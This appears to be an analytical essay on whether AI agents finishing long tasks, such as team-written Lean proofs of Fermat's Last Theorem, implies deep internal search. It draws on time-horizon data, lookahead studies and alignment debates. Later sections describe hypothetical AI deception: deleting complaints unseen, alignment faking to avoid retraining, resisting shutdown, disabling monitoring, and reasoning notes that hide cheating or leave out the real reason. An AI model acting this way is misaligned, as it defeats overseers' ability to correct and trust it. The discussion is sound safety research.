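### Two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Harnesses for teams of agents work on the same principle. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem is that the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The agents' run took about 11 days, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. They wrote 13 million lines of code and proved 30,300 theorems. The final proof uses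 29,500 of those theorems.

They kept track of the work with Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements an agent has split it into. Suppose one agent splits statement A into B and C, and another splits C into D and E. Once the team has proved B and D, an agent looking for work can see that E still needs a proof. Like the sailor who reads out a bearing, it can do its part without knowing why anyone wants A. But the agents that split A and C had to judge which smaller statements would be enough to prove them.

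People had already found the overall strategy for the proof. Anthropic says that the agents followed a published simplification of Wiles's proof, and that the researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally told them which major result to work on next. A mathematician who formalizes a known proof also starts with its main ideas. The achievement is still very large, because a proof written for people skips thousands of steps that Lean requires.

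*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run that used neither Prove2Me nor a researcher's directions. A thousand agents finished in 28.7 hours. They produced about 2 billion tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 6 billion in the first run, and their proof was a seventh as long. Each agent could run Lean and edit its own copy of the files, and a grader checked any work the agent submitted to the shared copy. The agents also shared an ordinary database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work.

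One agent acted as lead, with instructions to split the problem among 999 helpers. The harness sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, about one every hour and a half, each encouraging it to keep going. The division into lead and helpers probably made coordination easier. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate well when they can treat each other as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but have trouble as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

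We can't tell from the lead's job description whether it acted as a central planner. It could have compared many ways of dividing the proof, or gone down the list it was given. That list contained the theorem and 59 intermediate milestones, and the team also started with 47 lemmas from the first run, so much of the dividing was done before the lead began.

### What a time horizon measures

The Fermat runs are single projects. A more systematic measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task an agent should complete half the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates it by timing skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and fitting a curve to each agent's successes and failures.

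In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. The best public model's horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

The 27 hours is how long the work would take a person. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR tries to exclude work that divides easily into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems would count as a one-hour task. A more typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

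The trend is more certain than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

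Time horizons are very weak evidence of how an agent succeeds. METR tests each model with a harness chosen to suit it, so the score measures the two together. A model can also complete longer tasks just by making fewer mistakes, without planning differently. If a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake makes the task fail, the chance of success is pⁿ. This falls to one half at 69 steps when p = 0.99, and at 693 steps when p = 0.999. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, which lengthens the horizon further, also without requiring them to look ahead.

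Agents also look better on tasks with automatic scoring than on ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Removing or changing the outside structure

Researchers have to remove or change the notes and task lists to find out how much they contribute. The Fermat project comes close to such a test because the team made its first attempts before adopting Prove2Me. In those attempts, agents had some early success but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped cooperating effectively. Their work supplied only about 7% of the substantial lines in the final proof. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory that helped build Prove2Me, credits the platform with making the proof possible.

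This is a before-and-after comparison, like the early studies of surgical checklists, and Prove2Me did several things. Besides keeping the graph, it made Lean run faster and let agents search for theorems to reuse. The second run succeeded without Prove2Me, though it had a newer model, many more agents and a head start of 47 lemmas. So the agents didn't need that particular platform, but in both successful runs they had some shared record of who was doing what.

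In September 2025, Anthropic published a more controlled comparison of two features it sells, using its own set of difficult search tasks. One feature automatically deletes old material from the model's context, and the other gives the model files in which to keep notes. Deletion alone improved performance by 29%, and the two together improved it by 39%. Adding notes to deletion therefore improved performance by about 8% (1.39 / 1.29), much less than deletion alone did. These tasks were short compared with an 11-day proof, and notes should matter more when there is more to forget.

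Dividing work among several agents can help or hurt. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team, keeping the tools and the amount of computing similar. On financial analysis, which splits into separate questions, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the ones before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Agents in a team use part of their effort to tell each other what they have done, which isn't worthwhile when only one of them can usefully work at a time. Formal proofs are unusually well suited to teams because Lean checks every piece, so no agent has to take another's work on trust.

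Another experiment removed the need to plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a complete plan and all the facts they needed. At each turn, the model only had to look up some numbers and add them to a running total. Many models still got worse as the turns went by. When the researchers put mistakes into the record of earlier turns, the models made more new ones, although models trained to reason at length before answering largely avoided this. An agent can therefore fail at a long task even with a complete plan, so failure isn't by itself evidence that the agent planned badly.

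### Search in written reasoning

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer. Their search may be visible in this text, and researchers have no equivalent for people. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had 27 models play each other at four-in-a-row, the game van Opheusden's team used to study people. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 took part, but their developers release only summaries of their reasoning. The analysis therefore covers 14 models with complete texts, mostly from open families such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi.

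GPT-5 then read each of 9,696 passages and listed every move, reply and counter-reply explicitly considered in it. The average maximum depth, counting both players' moves, ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 moves across the models, with a mean of 1.78. A depth of 1 means the model considered its own possible moves but no replies to them. The estimate for people is 4 to 6 moves.

Models that searched more won more often. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, also played better when the researchers set it to reason for longer, which is good evidence that the search itself helped. The benefit seemed to come from breadth, the number of first moves a model considered. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for breadth, depth didn't help predict the win rate. But breadth and depth tended to rise together, and with only 14 models it is hard to separate their effects.

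The models also seemed to ignore much of their lookahead. Suppose one move leads to a position that looks worth 3 points, but the model's text includes a reply that would reduce it to −2. Another move looks worth 1, even after the best reply. A player who used the lookahead would choose the second move, while a player who judged only the immediate position would choose the first. Chen and colleagues fitted both kinds of player to the models' choices. The short-sighted player predicted better for every model they fitted, and it was right in 71% of the 1,748 turns where exactly one of the two was right. When the researchers deleted selected paragraphs from the reasoning, the results again suggested that the choice depended mostly on the shallow parts.

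The ranges for people and AI are less directly comparable than they look. The human range comes from a model fitted to people's moves, and it is higher than people's own accounts of their thinking suggest. The AI range comes from what the models wrote, which is closer to one of those accounts. The gap might have been much smaller if researchers had asked the human players to think aloud and counted the moves they named.

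Written reasoning can also leave out search that a model did, so it is better evidence of what the model considered than of what it didn't. A model does a lot of computation between one word and the next, and none of it appears in the text. A phrase such as "this makes a double threat" covers several future moves without naming any, so GPT-5 would have had nothing to list. In another experiment, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

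### Adding lookahead from outside

Even if models can do long tasks while looking so little ahead, forcing them to look further can help a lot. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, where agents answered questions by following links in a network of facts. To find the birthplace of a film's director, for example, an agent has to go from the film to the director and then to a town. Each network contained a route to the answer, and the agent could see where every link led.

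The researchers compared three ways of choosing links with the same model, LLaMA 3.1 8B. The first took the link that looked best at each step. The second, beam search, kept several promising routes open but still ranked them by how good each step looked. The third, lookahead, simulated some steps ahead along each route and chose based on where the route led. As the routes got longer, accuracy fell quickly for the first two methods and more slowly for lookahead.

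The step-by-step methods went wrong mostly at the first choice, where they often picked a link that looked relevant but led nowhere useful. The differences between methods disappeared when the researchers made them all start with the right link, and every method failed when started with a bad one.

Wang and colleagues also prove that an agent which chooses each step only by how good it looks can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose link A scores 0.8 and link B scores 0.6, but A leads to nothing and B leads to a reward of M. The agent takes A however large M is, while an agent that looks past the link takes B. The proof shows that such traps can exist but doesn't show that they are common. An agent with limited lookahead has the same weakness if the reward lies beyond the last step it simulates.

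Their fix, FLARE, is a program around the model that simulates several routes, uses the results to choose the first step, takes that step and then plans again. With it, the small LLaMA model often beat the much larger GPT-4o reasoning step by step. This is evidence that search helps with some long tasks. But FLARE uses an exact map of where each action leads, and nobody has one for a thesis or a new piece of software. The agents that built the website got some of the same information by running their code, but only after they had written it.

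This result can be reconciled with the four-in-a-row study, because looking ahead helps only if the agent uses what it finds. Chen and colleagues' models wrote down future moves but mostly chose without using them, whereas FLARE makes the choice depend on the simulated outcome.

Some networks, like the Sokoban network, have learned to look ahead without anyone adding a search program. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied a strong chess network that chooses a move in a single pass. In a set of difficult positions, they could read the best move two turns ahead from its internal activity with 92% accuracy, and interfering with the information about that later move damaged its choice of the first one. Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that when the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, the last word of the second line was often active inside the network before the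 model began that line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". This internal activity wasn't visible in the written text. In both studies, the networks looked ahead over a few chess moves or one line of verse, not over a project.

### How well older results apply now

These experiments go out of date quickly. LLaMA 3.1 8B and GPT-4o date from 2024, and the best-known models in the four-in-a-row tournament date from 2025. Time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, so a failure in one of these models is weak evidence that Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would fail in the same way. The depth figures will probably go out of date first, since letting GPT-OSS-120B reason for longer was enough to enlarge its search. Outsiders also can't easily repeat the study on the strongest models if developers release only summaries of the models' reasoning.

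Results about harnesses can go out of date just as fast. A platform that rescued the first Fermat run in August was unnecessary for a different team by November. The need for some kind of external record seems likely to last longer. The second team produced about 2 billion tokens, far more than any of its agents could take in at once, and a better model that attempts a bigger project will face the same problem. The mathematical result about traps doesn't depend on the model, but it applies only to agents that judge each step by how it looks at the time. Newer reasoning models can try an idea and backtrack if it fails, all before they act, so it is uncertain how many of them still judge steps this way.

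## What the human evidence implies about search inside AI

It is tempting to reason that an agent which finishes a very long task must have searched over plans for the whole of it. The evidence about people supports a counterargument:

1. People finish long-horizon work with shallow mental search and a lot of outside structure.
2. AI agents can have the same kinds of structure.
3. An AI agent could therefore finish long-horizon work without unified internal search.
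4. An agent's success at long tasks is therefore weak evidence that it uses unified internal search.

Finishing a long project is weaker evidence of unified internal search if outside structure can help agents finish without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that we give an agent a 50% chance of using such search and then see it finish a long project. If 80% of agents with such search would have finished, against 5% of agents without it, the probability that this agent uses it rises to 80 / (80 + 5), or 94%. If notes and task lists would have let 60% of the agents without it finish, the probability rises only to 80 / (80 + 60), or 57%. The studies of people are a reason to think that the figure for agents without such search may be well above 5%. They aren't evidence against search, since finishing raises the probability in both cases.

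The argument is only about whether long tasks require unified internal search, and many probably don't. Some training methods may still produce it, and a system without it could still be dangerous.

### Keeping a goal without a full plan

Shallow search and outside structure aren't quite enough for people. Patients with frontal lobe damage left tasks unstarted even with written rules in front of them, so people also need a way to retain a goal and recall it at the right time. An AI agent probably needs this too, but retaining a goal is different from comparing plans. A harness can partly meet this need by making the model read its list of unfinished work at the start of every session, whereas nobody made the patients look at their rule card.

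Soares argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that a steady goal and success at long tasks are almost the same thing, because a system that reliably finishes long projects has to keep returning to its target despite obstacles. Soares calls this behaviour "wanting". People don't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might start to talk about its goals, whatever was going on inside it, if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

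Because Soares defines wanting by behaviour, an agent can want something without unified internal search. A student who thinks four steps ahead every morning and always aims at the same degree wants the degree in this sense. Soares also finds it hard to imagine a persistent long-term planner without fairly strong optimization inside it, but that optimization could consist of many short, successive searches.

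Soares's argument against planning everything in advance actually favours short searches. Suppose a biologist will run ten experiments with three possible results each. A complete plan would have to cover 3^10 = 59,049 sequences of results, and only one of them will happen. It is much easier to wait for each result, think about it and choose the next experiment.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that Soares overstates the connection between wanting and long tasks. One of Soares's examples was writing a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. Christiano pointed out that an author can decide what will happen, note it down, and consult the note while writing. If a character will steal a necklace in chapter 30, whoever writes chapter 4 only has to read the note and have the character admire the necklace. Deciding that a theft would make a good ending may still take some search,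 but nobody has to keep all the chapters in mind at once.

Some evidence suggests that adaptable agents do better at longer tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* used small, automatically generated tests of abilities such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on a simple adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. This fits Soares's view, but stronger models tend to do better on most tests, so general ability could explain much of the correlation. The correlation also doesn't show whether the models adapted by searching over whole plans.

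### Faster machines and unfamiliar tasks

People may look only a few steps ahead because mental search is slow. A computer might search much deeper, though speed alone helps less than one might expect. If each step has two options and a machine checks every branch, working a million times faster lets it look only about 20 steps further in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million. With ten options per step, it can look only six steps further. A machine that prunes well can look much further, as chess programs do. So the human evidence shows that shallow search can be enough, but it doesn't show that an AI will search as little as people do.

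Another objection is that the habits and institutions people rely on are products of search, through cultural evolution or deliberate design. This is largely true, so it would be wrong to claim that long projects need no search anywhere. But people can use these methods without repeating the search that produced them, and an AI model can learn them from human writing. The agent doing the work may therefore not need to do that search itself, although it still has to choose a suitable method and notice when the method fails.

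An agent may also compare whole plans in its notes. Its success then depends on deep search, but not on unified *internal* search. So we can't conclude from the argument about people that a successful agent did little searching overall.

Unfamiliar tasks are a harder problem for the analogy, because no one has a routine for them. *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* describes Gillen abandoning the view that AI could be extremely useful without goals. Gillen now thinks a system can overcome new obstacles only if it has some model of why actions lead to outcomes and chooses actions for that reason. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* applies a similar argument to AI that could greatly speed up science, on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. Such work would involve many different obstacles that nobody had met before.

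Choosing actions for their consequences requires looking ahead, but perhaps not far. A researcher with no routine to follow can try something, record the result and think again. This fails when every promising first step leads to a dead end that only a longer search would reveal, as in the networks of facts where step-by-step agents went wrong. So some long tasks probably require deep search.

Success on an unfamiliar project is also stronger evidence of unified search than success on a familiar one. In the example with invented numbers, notes and task lists raised the success rate of agents without unified search from 5% to 60%. They would help that much only if someone already knew roughly what the tasks were. If they raised the rate to only 10% on a new kind of project, success would raise the probability of unified search to 80 / (80 + 10), or 89%.

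### How much long-range planning gains

Even a machine that could plan far ahead might gain little from doing so. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), argue that better reasoning helps less as plans get longer, because the world becomes too unpredictable. For example, a sophisticated model easily beats a simple one at forecasting tomorrow's weather, but not at forecasting a particular day next year.

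If the error in a forecast doubles every month, cutting the starting error to a thousandth of its usual size extends how far ahead the forecast is useful by only about ten months, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

Barak and Edelman expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. An engineer's bridge design can be tested before anyone builds the bridge, but it may take years to find out whether a company strategy works. They doubt that a firm run by an AI would have a large advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. If they are right, people could get most of the benefit of AI from systems with only short-term goals.

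They cite Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2. Critics replied that this is weak evidence about planning. Firms also choose chief executives for qualities such as experience and charm, which would lower the average score even if reasoning helped a great deal. The data also can't be used to estimate what abilities far beyond the human range would add.

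A more important objection is that some long-term plans don't depend on detailed forecasts. An investor who has no idea what the world will be like in ten years can still expect more money to help. Similarly, an AI with a distant goal could acquire computers and money now and decide how to use them later. So even if deep planning gains little, a system with long-term goals might outcompete people by being better at each short step.

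### Whether training favours search

Hubinger and colleagues' compression argument is that training may favour models that search because a general search method is simpler than a long list of answers. Ivan Vendrov replied in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) that a short program can be extremely slow. For example, a computer can sort a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. That takes very few lines of code, but ten different items need an average of 10! shuffles, about 3.6 million.

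A neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each answer. Vendrov imagines one with at most 50 steps in a row and a small working memory. If it uses those steps to compare options, it can't also use them to apply a better rule of thumb, so training may favour the rule. Vendrov makes an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as random mazes. The Sokoban network, which learned to search in puzzles that kept changing, fits this exception.

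The limit on computation matters less for models that write out long reasoning. Each token they write takes another run through the network, so a model with 50 steps per run that writes 10,000 tokens has 500,000 steps in a row. Training could therefore favour search in the written reasoning even if it favours rules of thumb within each run.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as search. Vendrov uses the word to mean evaluating many candidates and returning the best. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, uses it for any general method that takes in a goal and returns a way to reach it. People are quite good at this second kind of search, and Wentworth notes that they spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies, not on comparing complete solutions. Experiments on lookahead depth show that people compare few sequences of actions, but this doesn't mean they lack a general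 ability to solve problems. An AI that resembled people might also compare few plans and still be able to pursue almost any goal.

The length of training tasks probably matters too. Barak and Edelman point out that an agent rewarded only at the end of a long task may almost never get a reward. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, the agent gets through 10 steps 60% of the time, but through 100 steps only 0.6%. They therefore expected developers to train powerful models on short tasks, and thought such models would be unlikely to develop long-term goals. Training a model to pass the tests for one piece of software doesn't reward it for doing badly on that piece to make the next one easier.

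One long reply to their essay describes how short tasks could produce long-term goals anyway. Suppose a company scores its programming AI by what users report in the first hour. The AI might learn to write code that deletes complaints. The company discovers this months later and uses those cases to train the AI not to do it. The AI could learn to leave complaints alone, or to delete them only when nobody will ever find out. In the second case, it would have a goal that depends on what people discover months later, even though the company only wanted good software.

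The reply also suggests that training could select models with long-term goals. Suppose 95% of candidate models care only about the current task and cheat whenever it helps, while 5% have some distant goal and behave well to avoid having it changed. Removing the cheats would leave the 5%. Nobody knows how often training produces models with distant goals. These arguments are also about goals rather than planning, and a model with a distant goal could still plan only a few steps at a time.

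Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its actions, had little success outside games when Barak and Edelman wrote. Developers now use it widely to train reasoning models. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that reinforcement learning is more dangerous than training a model to predict text, and that many reasons for optimism about language models apply less than they once did.

### Capable systems built from separate roles

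Developers can also choose where much of the planning happens. Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model* (2023), proposes organising AI systems roughly as people organise a large institution. To build a factory, for example:

1. Several models propose plans.
2. Other models criticise and compare them.
3. People choose a plan with the help of these comparisons.
4. Separate systems carry out small parts of it, each with a budget and a deadline.
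5. Monitors report problems, and the people and models revise the plan.

This arrangement does search over plans for the whole project, but people can see the search. *Role Architectures*, also by Drexler, points out that proposing a long-term plan can be a short task. A model might write a ten-year plan in a few minutes and have no part in carrying it out. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler compares this arrangement to the institutions that sent spacecraft to the Moon, where no single person understood everything.

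The analogy with institutions is useful because Drexler is proposing a way to build AI, not inferring how existing models work. But dividing up the roles doesn't limit what happens inside each model. Soares objected in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) that either the separate parts would be too weak to matter, or one of them would be intelligent enough to contain the whole alignment problem. A model that can design an unprecedented kind of factory might need a powerful search of its own, and could prefer plans that serve a hidden goal. Drexler answers that other models and people can reject its proposals, so no single component has to be trustworthy.

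Using several critics works best when they make different mistakes. If three independent critics each miss a dangerous flaw 10% of the time, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three could miss it 10% of the time. Drexler allows one model to fill every role, but also recommends varying the training and giving critics opposing tasks. It may be hard to tell whether these measures have made the critics independent enough.

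People may also decide that the extra checks take too much time or effort. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, by a sympathetic reader, lists questions that Drexler leaves open, including when people would still want agents. For a task with many urgent decisions, such as defending a computer network during an attack, a company might prefer one agent that can act immediately.

### Whether a system without search would be safer

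A system can competently do the wrong thing without searching. In *Malign generalization without internal search*, Matthew Barnett imagines training a lunar lander in a simulation where every landing pad is red. The lander learns a few fixed rules, such as which thruster to fire when red ground is to the left. If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, it will steer skilfully into the crater. Hubinger's maze agent could make the same kind of mistake using search, but removing search wouldn't eliminate such mistakes.

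Hubinger replied that a system probably needs optimization to be capable enough to pose a serious risk. Barnett answered that fixed rules could call on powerful tools, including ones that search. For example, a rule might send a request to a route planner whenever the system detects red ground. The planner would work perfectly, but the rule would choose the wrong destination. Someone who inspected the system only for a central search process would miss this error.

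An agent and its notes can pursue a goal as steadily as a single planner. A model that forgets everything each night but reads "open the factory by June" each morning would still find another supplier if one failed. Soares warns that a system very good at getting round obstacles might treat people trying to shut it down as another obstacle. It might also be pursuing something other than what its developers intended, much as people invented birth control although evolution had selected them for having descendants.

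Christiano thinks this comparison leaves out an important difference. If the goal is in the instructions, people can change what the agent pursues by changing the instructions, and the usual arguments about dangerous AI assume that they can't. This advantage of keeping a goal in a file depends on the model having no strong goals of its own and on people controlling the file. An agent that can edit its own instructions may not offer the same protection.

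Written plans can help people supervise an agent for a similar reason. A reviewer who reads "turn off the monitoring system before the update" can ask why and stop the agent before it acts. *Role Architectures* recommends storing information in a form that lets people check where it came from and how the agent used it, though this may make the agent less capable. Drexler has argued elsewhere that people need to understand an AI's proposals more than the process that produced them, as when an engineer checks a bridge design without knowing how its designer thought of it.

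That is reasonable when people can test the proposal itself. It is less reassuring for a business strategy whose effects will take years to appear, or for code with a well-hidden flaw. The reviewer may need to know why the model chose the plan, but the model's written explanation may leave out the real reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations usually did so when it had used a hint. Drexler also accepts that notes in ordinary language may not mean what they appear to mean, and advises against relying on them.

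Researchers can test whether an AI agent relies on its notes by changing them. If they replace "use supplier A" with "use supplier B" and the agent still uses A, it is getting the decision from somewhere else. If it switches to B, the note probably affects what it does, but the agent may also have reasons it never wrote down.

Training can make notes less informative too. If developers punish a model whenever its notes mention cheating, it may learn either to stop cheating or to describe cheating in harmless words, and the notes would look better in both cases. Developers can reduce this risk by rewarding or punishing only the model's actions, and not its notes, but the model could still learn to hide things if honest notes help people catch it.

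There may also be far too much for a person to read. The second Fermat team's 2 billion tokens are roughly 1.5 billion words, if a token averages three quarters of a word. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 100,000 hours to read them, or about 50 years of full-time work. A person could read a short plan and the most important decisions, but would have to rely on other AI systems to check the rest.
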